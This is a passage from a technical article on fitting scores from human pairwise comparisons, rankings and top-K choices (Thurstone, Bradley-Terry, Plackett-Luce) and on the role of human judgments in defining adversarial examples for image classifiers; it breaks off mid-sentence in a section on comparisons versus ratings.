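# Learning from human comparisons and top-K choices, and their use for classifiers under attack

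## Comparisons, class labels and adversarial examples

A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two items is better, larger or closer to a reference. In a top-K choice, the person picks the K best or closest items from a larger set without ranking them. Psychologists built a theory of measurement on comparisons in the 1920s. AI developers now use them to train language models and robots, to fit programs that compute how alike two images look, and to find out which of two systems people prefer. A smaller body of research uses comparisons with classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) whose inputs an attacker has altered to cause mistakes.

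### Kinds of question

In this example, R is a horse photograph that is slightly too dark, and A, B, C and D are altered copies of it. A is brighter, B is rotated by three degrees, C has a faint grain over every pixel, and D has a small repainted patch around the head that makes most people see a deer.

| Kind of question | Example | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | What animal is in D? | One category for one image: deer |
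| Rating | How close is A to R, from 1 to 10? | One number for one image: 7 |
| Comparison | Is A or C the better photograph? | One ordered pair: A over C |
| Two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) with a reference | Is A or C closer to R? | One ordered pair, tied to R: C over A |
| Odd-one-out | Which of A, B and D fits least with the other two? | If D: A and B are more alike than A and D, or B and D |
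| Top-K choice, K = 2 | Which two of the four are closest to R? | Two unordered groups: B and C over A and D |
| Ranking | Put all four in order of closeness to R | A full order: C, B, A, D |

A class label or a rating describes one image, while every other row of the table describes a relation between images. Labels are coarse. A, B and C would all be labeled "horse", with no record of how they differ. Ratings are finer, but they depend on the rater's private scale, which may drift over an afternoon and need not match anyone else's. A comparison avoids that scale but doesn't record the size of the difference, so "A over C" could mean a slight preference or a strong one.

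The 2AFC form has no "about the same" option. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) uses this form to test whether a tiny change can reverse a similarity metric's choice between two images without changing a human's choice.

Rankings and top-K choices can be broken down into pairwise comparisons. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a person who ranks four specimens in the order B, D, A, C has in effect made six pairwise judgements, and that twenty specimens form 190 pairs. A top-K choice from n items yields K(n − K) ordered pairs, so picking the best five of twenty settles 75 of the 190 but doesn't determine the order within the chosen five or the remaining fifteen. Separate pairwise answers can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which is impossible in a single ranking. In practice the difference may be small. Thurstone's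 colleague Hevner had 370 people rank twenty samples of handwriting, and the resulting scale was almost identical to one from paired comparisons.

### From lifted weights to preference learning

Thurstone came to these questions from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as weight or brightness relate to what people sense. In its classic experiment, a person lifts two cylinders and names the heavier one. The answers for the same pair vary from trial to trial, and in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) Thurstone used that variation to measure distances between objects on an inner scale. He supposed that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, so people nearly always put two objects in the same order if they are far apart on the scale, but often reverse them if they are close. The proportion of trials in which A is judged greater than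 B therefore gives the distance between them, with one half meaning zero distance. The calculation does not require a physical weight, and Thurstone applied it to handwriting and children's drawings as well as to grey papers. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that he found it more interesting to ask his students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. He treated the nationality question as a severe test of the law in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*.

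Thurstone's method gives positions only to items that people have compared. Preference learning, a field of machine learning, uses people's answers to fit a function that computes a score from an item's features, and the function can then score items that nobody has compared. Early methods date from the late 1990s, and ordering search results and recommending products became standard applications. Some methods learn one score per item, while others predict the winner of each pair and then look for the ordering that contradicts the fewest predictions. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores, or its extension to rankings, the Plackett-Luce model. Ordinary class labels can also be treated as preferences, since choosing "horse" for a picture amounts to preferring "horse" to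 every other available label.

### Quality and perception

In two rows of the table, the same person compares the same two pictures, A and C, and gives opposite answers because the questions differ. When asked which is the better photograph, the person chooses A, because R was too dark and A is brighter. When asked which is closer to R, the person chooses C, because the grain hardly shows. Researchers call both answers preferences, but the first is a judgement of quality and the second is a judgement of perceived similarity.

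Two people who want different things can judge quality differently without either being wrong. Judgements of perception allow less of this disagreement, but still some. Thurstone treated the two cases differently. He thought it was probably safe to assume that a group's impressions of lifted weights spread in a bell curve around a common value. He was less certain about handwriting, and made the assumption only for groups that prejudice had not divided. Years later he gave artichokes and oysters as cases where the bell curve would almost certainly fail. When a group is divided, the average score may not describe any of its members.

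When human comparisons are used to train language models, robots and search tools, or to choose between rival models by vote, people mostly judge quality. Perceptual distances, which are computed measures of how different two inputs look or sound, rely on judgements of perception, as does most work that applies human comparisons to classifiers under attack. The same arithmetic turns both kinds of judgement into scores, so it is easy to lose track of which question people answered.

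### Classifiers and how to attack them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. For a picture, the input is a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. A neural network classifier computes a probability for each category and outputs the most probable one. It is trained on examples with class labels. The training program computes a loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. Three datasets recur in this literature: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

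Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a wrong category of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was hard to see. In one set of pictures that the network had classified correctly, the changes made it label every picture an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly, but it classified none of the adversarial digits correctly. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different data.

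How bad such a result is depends on what the attacker may do, which is specified in a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular label), knowledge (everything about the network, or only its outputs) and capabilities (which alterations count). They advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the horse with a deer. Success rates under different threat models cannot be compared either, a point that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, repeats for attacks on such systems.

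For images, the attacker's capabilities usually take the form of a limit on an Lp norm, one of a family of pixel-by-pixel measures of the size of an alteration. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ones. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The choice of norm matters because two alterations can have the same L2 norm and look very different. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in a grey image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. L0 is then 10,000, L2 is 1 and L∞ is 0.01. If the attacker instead flips one pixel from black to white, all three norms equal 1.

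Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found an attack that takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack keeps only that direction and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, so the alteration has an L∞ size of at most ε. Each shift has very little effect alone, but there are thousands of them and they all raise the loss. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, the network labels a panda a "gibbon" after a change that no viewer would notice. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and, after each one, bring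 any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

In each round of adversarial training, the program attacks the current network on a batch of training images, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this as a two-player problem in which the attacker picks the allowed alteration that makes the loss largest, and training picks the parameters that make this worst loss smallest. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack) of 46% against the repeated-step attack. By 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had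 reached 73.71% against a standard set of four attacks, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still lists adversarial training and its variants among the most widely used defences.

### Why the definition depends on people

In that procedure, the program alters the image and keeps the label. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a scheme in which the network requests labels for new images, except that a rule replaces the human labeller and copies the label of the nearby original. The rule gives correct labels only if an alteration within the limit never changes what a person would call the picture. Szegedy and colleagues had started from the same assumption.

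*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example, in the broadest sense, as an input that an attacker has made so that the classifier's label differs from an oracle's. For pictures, the oracle is human labelling. This definition is hard to use because researchers would have to consult people about every candidate, so they limit the norm of the perturbation instead.

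The substitute can be large when two images look alike and small when they differ in a way that matters to people. Copy B, the horse turned by three degrees, looks almost the same as R, but nearly every pixel has a new value, so the Lp distance is large. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) uses slight rotations to make this point. Copy D shows the opposite problem. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and robust networks still classified it as a 3. They also tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test digits, to keep the same output under any alteration up to an L∞ size of 0.4. On digits that the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, the network's labels matched those of human labellers 12% of the time, because the guarantee kept its output the same even when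 the correct label had changed.

The problem does not seem limited to MNIST, which allows unusually large alterations. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some showed no clear object, while others showed a convincing picture of the wrong class. The judges were three members of the research team plus the language model GPT-4, so the exact count deserves little weight. Still, the result suggests that labels that no longer fit account for part of the gap between the network's 74% accuracy under attack and 100%.

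People can also check whether an alteration is invisible, a stricter condition that many definitions include. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes two pictures that seem identical to the human eye. A visibly grainy picture of a horse fails this condition, although it still shows a horse. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 human ratings of images from attacks without a norm limit, whose inventors had called the results imperceptible. People could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones.

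A better distance would help, but any distance has limits. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone who had it could classify a new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself, as Tramèr and colleagues prove. Human judgements of closeness don't always match class labels either. Most people would say that copy D looks more like R than a photograph of some other horse does, but would still label D a deer. A perceptual distance fitted to such judgements, like the one that *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses to bound attacks, can therefore improve on pixel counting, but it does not remove the need to ask what an image shows.

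*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that ImageNet classifiers that are robust under a norm limit can still have category boundaries far from human ones, and concludes that only direct tests of behaviour can establish agreement. The study covers only ready-made models and a single L∞ limit.

Some classifiers don't need human judgments of similarity. An attacker who disguises malware has to keep the program harmful, but the new file doesn't have to resemble the old one. For images, human judgments are hard to use because an attack may query the network thousands of times, and nobody can answer a question at every step. People are also poor at stating distances as numbers and better at saying which images are closer, so *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaces the norm with a top-K choice.

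## Turning comparisons and rankings into scores

Comparisons and top-K choices contain no scores, so a program has to infer them. The usual method builds on Thurstone's account of how people answer, in which the impression that an item makes fluctuates around a typical value:

$$u_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

An item's impression on a person is u = s + ε, where s is the typical value, which serves as the item's score, and ε is random noise. The person picks the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. This kind of model requires an assumption about the distribution of the noise. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

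### From noise to probabilities

Thurstone chose noise that follows a bell curve. The difference between two such impressions follows a bell curve too, and A wins whenever the difference is positive. If σ is the spread of each item's noise and r is the correlation between the two, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

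where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In this form nobody can solve for the scores, because every new pair brings one observed proportion and also one unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with different simplifying assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets r to zero and gives every item the same spread, which becomes the unit of the scale. The denominator is then √2, and two items are one unit apart if people prefer one of them 76% of the time. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse work.

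The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same account with a different noise, the double exponential distribution, which falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). To see why, replace each impression u by T = e^(−u), so that the strongest impression has the smallest T. A short calculation gives

$$P(T_i > t) = \exp(-e^{s_i}\, t)$$

This is the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of e^s. The item whose clock rings first wins. When several such clocks are running, the chance that a given one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so

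$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If items A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881. Each unit of score difference multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

The choice between the two noise distributions matters little for pairs, because after rescaling the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) adds that the double exponential is not the only noise distribution that leads to the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs. A good fit to pair data therefore does not show which noise distribution produced it. Bradley-Terry is more convenient because its formula needs no integral and extends easily to rankings.

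### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Let w_ij be the number of times that people chose i over j. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Its logarithm is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left[s_i - \log\left(e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}\right)\right]$$

Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make this sum as large as possible. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, points out that ordinary logistic regression can find these scores. Every local maximum of the sum is also a global maximum, so a program that keeps increasing the sum will reach the maximum if one exists. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

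Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and nobody compares A with C. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so both score gaps are ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap between A and C is then 1.69, and the model predicts that A would win 84% of the time. Such predictions are a large part of the model's appeal, but this one rests entirely on the formula, without any direct comparison of A and C.

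With more items and more pairs there is usually no closed formula, and the program has to approach the answer in steps. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the standard procedure in 1929. It works with strengths, π = e^s, and updates them one at a time:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into a different update:

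$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}$$

Here p_ij is the chance that i beats j under the current strengths, so wins and losses count for more when the current strengths make them unlikely. If A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons and both strengths start at 1, the ratio of A's strength to B's should end at 2.33. Zermelo's update gives 1.94 after one round and 2.24 after two, while Newman's gives 2.33 after one. On larger problems, Newman found his update faster in every data set he tried, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also concludes that Newman's version may be more efficient.

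Small extensions cover some common features of real questionnaires. If people favour whichever image appears on the left, one extra parameter can multiply the strength of the left-hand item, as sports statisticians do for home advantage. If people can answer "about the same", a model by Rao and Kupper, described by Hunter, treats a tie as a perceived difference below a threshold and estimates the threshold along with the scores.

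### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the probabilities either. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, so a program has to fix the level by convention. Newman sets the average score to zero, which makes e^s the odds that an item with score s beats an average item. Hunter makes the strengths add up to one. Either way, a high score can't show that an item is good, because every item in the set may be bad. With ratings, people can express that by rating every item low.

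The unit of the scores also depends on how noisy the answers are. If a second group of people ranks the items the same way but answers with twice as much noise, the fitted gaps halve. A gap of 1 may therefore not mean the same thing in two studies.

Even differences between scores are meaningful only if comparisons link the items, either directly or through a chain of other items. If people compared horses only with horses and deer only with deer, adding the same amount to every horse score would not change how well the scores fit the data, so there is no way to tell from the data how a horse ranks against a deer.

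A connected drawing still doesn't guarantee finite scores. Suppose that horses and deer do meet and a horse wins every time. Raising all the horse scores then always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best. Finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, a condition that Hunter gives and that goes back to Ford (1957).

Real data easily violate this condition. Hunter fitted scores to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 87 drivers. Four of them came last in every race they entered, so he had to remove them for a solution to exist.

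Newman keeps such items by assuming in advance that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. An item that wins all ten of its comparisons with an item held at score 0 then gets a score of ln 11, about 2.4, where maximum likelihood would give infinity. The imaginary results also connect separate parts of the comparison graph, though only by assumption. The scores' precision depends on the rest of the graph, as a later section explains.

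### Rankings and top-K choices

In the clock picture, a ranking is simply the order in which the clocks ring. Random clocks of this kind have no memory: once one has rung, the others are as likely to ring next as if they had only just started. A ranking is therefore a series of separate choices, in which the person picks the best item, then the best of the remainder, and so on. This is the Plackett-Luce model. For K items numbered in their ranked order,

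$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

If A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. B then beats C with probability 0.731, so the most likely ranking, A, B, C, has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

| Ranking | Probability | Unordered top two |
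|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | A and B |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | A and B |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | A and C |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | A and C |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | B and C |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | B and C |

The probabilities of the three rankings that put A above B add up to 0.731, which is also the probability that A beats B in a direct comparison. Hunter proves that adding items to the list never changes the probabilities for the order of the others. One fit can therefore combine single comparisons with rankings of different lengths, such as races with 42 and 43 drivers.

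For an unordered top-K choice, the likelihood is the sum over all the rankings that agree with it. The order of the rejected items drops out, because the probabilities of all their possible orders add up to one. What remains is a sum over the orders inside the chosen set S:

$$P(S) = \sum_{\pi \in \text{orders of } S}\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{\pi(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\pi(j)}} + \sum_{m \notin S} e^{s_m}}$$

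In the example, a person who picks two of the three items picks A and B with probability 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. The sum has K! terms, which means 120 for a choice of five items and about 3.6 million for a choice of ten. The clocks offer a way around this. S is the chosen set exactly when all of its clocks ring before any of the others does, so

$$P(S) = \int_0^\infty \Lambda e^{-\Lambda t} \prod_{i \in S}\left(1 - e^{-t\,e^{s_i}}\right) dt, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{m \notin S} e^{s_m}$$

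A computer can evaluate this single integral quickly for any K.

Both formulas assume that people pick the best item first and work downwards. Someone might instead eliminate the worst item, then the next worst, until K are left. A and B would then remain with probability 0.665 instead of 0.702, even if that person's answers to single comparisons followed the same probabilities. The difference is modest here, but it shows that the likelihood of a top-K choice depends on how people choose. Researchers can check which method people use by recording the order of their clicks.

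### Whole rankings or pairs

There are two common ways to fit scores to rankings of K items. One is to use the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly. The other is to split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. OpenAI used the second method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's rankings of its responses.

Splitting treats the pairs as independent answers, though they aren't. In the example, multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.471 for the ranking A, B, C, but the true figure is 0.486. The product rule also assigns a probability of 0.127 to cycles, which a single ranking can't contain. Splitting still leads to the right scores in the long run, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model, but it makes the estimates less precise.

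In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this problem for scores that are a weighted sum of each item's known features. They prove that both estimators converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows, and that the full likelihood has the lower asymptotic variance, meaning that its estimates scatter less around the true weights when there are many rankings. In simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine items, and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the data grew, and the difference was larger for nine items than for four.

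The guarantees for limited data seem to favor splitting instead, because the error bound for the full likelihood grows with K and the bound for splitting does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof, and the simulations support that explanation. A more serious limit is that both the proofs and the simulations assume the Plackett-Luce model is correct. If people order the top of a list carefully but not the bottom, neither method has a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also cite advice against asking anyone to order more than seven items.

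Anyone who splits rankings into pairs should at least avoid counting the pairs as independent evidence. A ranking of nine items yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person's answer on one occasion, so error bars calculated as if they were 36 separate answers will be too narrow.

### Choosing the item with the highest score

People often fit scores to choose something, such as the best of several responses. A rule for making such choices is called a policy, and a greedy policy always takes the item with the highest fitted score. But a high score may be based on very little data. In Hunter's racing data, a driver who entered one race and came fourth scored 2.07 units above a driver who entered all 36 and finished twelfth on average. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the first driver would finish ahead of the second 89% of the time.

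Zhu and colleagues show that more data does not necessarily fix this problem. Their proof uses four options and two features, like four versions of an answer, each with or without a joke and with or without a heading. The joke lowers the true score by 1 and the heading raises it by 0.1, so the best version has a heading and no joke. Nearly all the comparisons are between "joke and heading" and "joke only", which measure the value of the heading very well but provide no information about the joke. Only one comparison, between "joke only" and the plain version, provides information about the joke.

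With probability 0.27, that one comparison goes the wrong way. The fit then gives the joke a positive value, and the greedy policy picks a version that contains it, at a loss of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of the common pair are added. The proof that the estimates converge still holds, because it measures error mainly in the directions that the comparisons cover, and the greedy policy goes wrong in a direction they barely cover.

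Zhu and colleagues address this with pessimism. The program collects all the feature weights compatible with the data, evaluates each policy under the weights that are worst for it, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. For weighted sums of features, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from each fitted score, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer data. Both versions with a joke now get a large penalty, while the version with only a heading gets a small one. The loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, a hundred times at each size, and the pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero while the greedy policy's did not.

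Pessimism requires comparisons that cover the best option reasonably well, or the penalty will fall on that option too. The penalty must also be measured against a reference item, since only differences between scores are known. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an item that appears often in the data. Hunter instead used a driver with a single race as the reference, setting that driver's score to zero, and as a result even the drivers with 36 races have standard errors above 1.

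When a neural network computes the scores, as in the reward models used to train language models, a program can't list all the compatible weights. Instead, developers of language models often keep the trained model close to the original one, so that its outputs stay similar to those people have compared. Zhu and colleagues regard their result as a theoretical reason for this practice.

### Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicates

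All of these fits depend on assumptions about people. One assumption is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this the core of his choice axiom in 1959, and Hunter shows that the Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to the axiom.

The Plackett-Luce model handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose that people asked which altered copy is closer to the horse photograph R choose equally often between B, which is slightly rotated, and C, which has a faint grain. If we add C′, which has a different random grain that nobody can tell from the first, the model predicts that each copy will get a third of the choices, so the combined share of the grainy copies rises from a half to two thirds. But people who see C and C′ as the same picture would presumably still choose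 B half the time and divide the other half between C and C′.

The same problem can arise with pairwise comparisons alone. Let C″ be a copy of C with slightly less grain, and suppose people prefer C″ to C 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, C″ must then also beat B 95% of the time, because B and C have equal scores. But such a small improvement seems unlikely to shift the choice between grain and rotation from 50% to 95%.

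The fault is the assumption that each item's noise is independent. Someone bothered by grain today will mark down C and C″ together. Thurstone's r allows for this. With a gap of 0.2 units and equal spreads of one unit, the better item wins 56% of the time if r is 0 and 92% of the time if r is 0.99. Thurstone described a judge in a generous mood who sees more merit than usual in both specimens of handwriting. He also described the opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

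Models with correlated noise are harder to fit, because the simple formula for a choice among many items no longer applies and estimating the correlations takes data. Thurstone suggested assuming the same correlation for all pairs, which makes the equations solvable but doesn't allow near-duplicates to be more correlated than other pairs. Economists often put similar items into groups that share part of their noise. Researchers who design their own questions can more simply keep near-duplicates out of the same choice set. They can also test the independence assumption by offering the same two items alongside different alternatives and checking whether the odds of choosing one over the other change. This matters for classifiers under attack because the candidates shown to people are often altered copies of a single image.

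### Cycles and inconsistent odds

Giving each item a single score also forces a kind of transitivity. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, though a person's answers can still form a cycle by chance.

In the earlier example, A beat B and B beat C in 7 of 10 comparisons each, which implied that A would beat C 84% of the time. Suppose that people now compare A with C and choose A only 6 times in 10. The new fit predicts 60% for A over B and for B over C, and 70% for A over C, but people actually chose A over B and B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Checking each item's total wins would not reveal this mismatch, because the fit uses only those totals and the number of comparisons for each pair, and so reproduces the totals exactly.

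Scores can completely hide a cycle of preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 7 of 10 comparisons, all three items have the same number of wins. They receive equal scores, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference. Such cycles can arise when people attend to different things in different pairs, such as brightness in one and sharpness in the next.

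The remedy starts with comparing the predicted and observed rates for each pair. If the comparisons still give a consistent order but the odds do not multiply, a model with weaker assumptions may be enough. One such model requires only that, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The rates of 70%, 70% and 60% in the example violate even this requirement, although A still usually beats C. If the majority choices form a cycle, no single score per item can represent them. A program can then predict the winner of each pair directly, or give each item several scores, one for each quality that people consider.

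### One scale for all judges

Pooling answers from many people assumes that they share one set of scores. If they don't, the pooled answers can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. Suppose that three people rank three options in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Pooling can also hide a disagreement. If half the judges choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, the two items get equal scores, as if nobody could tell them apart. Adding more judges from the same two groups would only make that result look more certain. The usual response is to fit separate scores for each group, or to infer the groups from the answers if they aren't known beforehand. Both methods need more answers per person than a single pooled scale does.

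Judges may also agree on the order and differ only in how carefully they answer. If half of them answer at random, no item can win more than 75% of its comparisons on average. For two items fitted on their own, that limits the gap between their scores to ln 3, or about 1.1, however obvious the difference is to the careful half. Models for crowdsourced work estimate each judge's reliability together with the scores, so that erratic answers count for less. This requires judges whose questions overlap, because a judge who saw only pairs that nobody else saw can't be checked against anyone.

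## Comparisons against ratings: error, time and information

A rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information. A comparison between two items has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. The case for collecting comparisons therefore depends on people making fewer errors or taking less time when they compare than when they rate.

### Seven tasks, answered both ways

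In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment randomly assigned its 100 participants either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. In the city task, for example, one group estimated sixteen distances between American cities, while the other saw two pairs of cities at a time and picked the pair that was farther apart.

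To measure both groups' errors in the same way, the researchers turned the numeric answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means the share of answers on which participants disagreed. The times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Items | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
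|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines for a product | 10 | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 25 | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 8 | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 16 | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 10 | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
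| Relevance of an image to a search | 20 | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons do better than ratings in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. For city distances, the order of two estimates was wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. An answer with that error rate gives less than a hundredth of a bit about which distance is larger, while one with an error rate of 17% gives about a third of a bit. For taglines the gap is only two percentage points, which may be due to chance with about fifty people in each group.

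The times are harder to compare because the two versions did not require the same number of answers. The rating version asked about every item, but Shah and colleagues do not report how many pairs the comparison version contained. If each item appeared in one pair, the comparison version needed half as many answers. In that case, estimating one city distance took 19 seconds and comparing two took 10.5 seconds, so comparison was 3.6 times as fast per task but only 1.8 times as fast per answer. On the same assumption, a comparison took longer than a rating for taglines, circles and search results. Participants earned 20 cents for either version, so the experiments do not show that a single comparison is cheaper either.

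### Sorted ratings and direct comparisons

There is a tempting argument that ratings must always be at least as good. Anyone who has ratings can sort them and read off the comparisons, but nobody can recover the ratings from the comparisons. Information theory seems to back this up with the data-processing inequality: processing a set of data cannot add information about the thing that the data measure. If T is the truth and R the ratings, then

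$$I(T;\ \mathrm{sort}(R)) \le I(T;\ R)$$

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another.

The inequality holds for sorted ratings, but a person's direct comparison is a separate measurement. Someone who sees two circles side by side can pick the larger one without estimating the area of either. A tendency to overestimate areas then does no harm, since it affects both circles. In the experiment, sorted estimates of area were wrong three times as often as direct comparisons.

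The inequality does apply when researchers derive comparisons from existing ratings, as they often do in machine learning. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, trained a network to score how well a caption fits an image, once with 12,485 ratings and once with the same number of comparisons derived from ratings. They compared the order of each network's scores on new examples with the order of the human ratings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.811 with ratings and 0.800 with comparisons. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar experiment with paintings, in which the networks trained on comparisons generally did worse than the one trained on ratings, even with ten comparisons per painting. These experiments measure how much worse a network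 does when it is trained only on the order of the ratings, not whether people would have made fewer errors by comparing directly.

### How noisy a comparison may be

Even with a lower error rate per answer, comparisons may not give better scores for a whole set of items, because each comparison carries less information than a rating. Shah and colleagues studied this trade-off with two simple models. In the first, a rating is the item's true score plus bell-curve noise with spread σ_c. The second is Thurstone's Case V, where the noise in the perceived difference between two items has spread σ_o. The n answers are divided evenly among the d items for ratings, or among all possible pairs for comparisons.

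Their yardstick is the minimax risk, here the average squared error per item that the best possible estimation method achieves when the true scores are as unfavourable as they can be. For ratings it is

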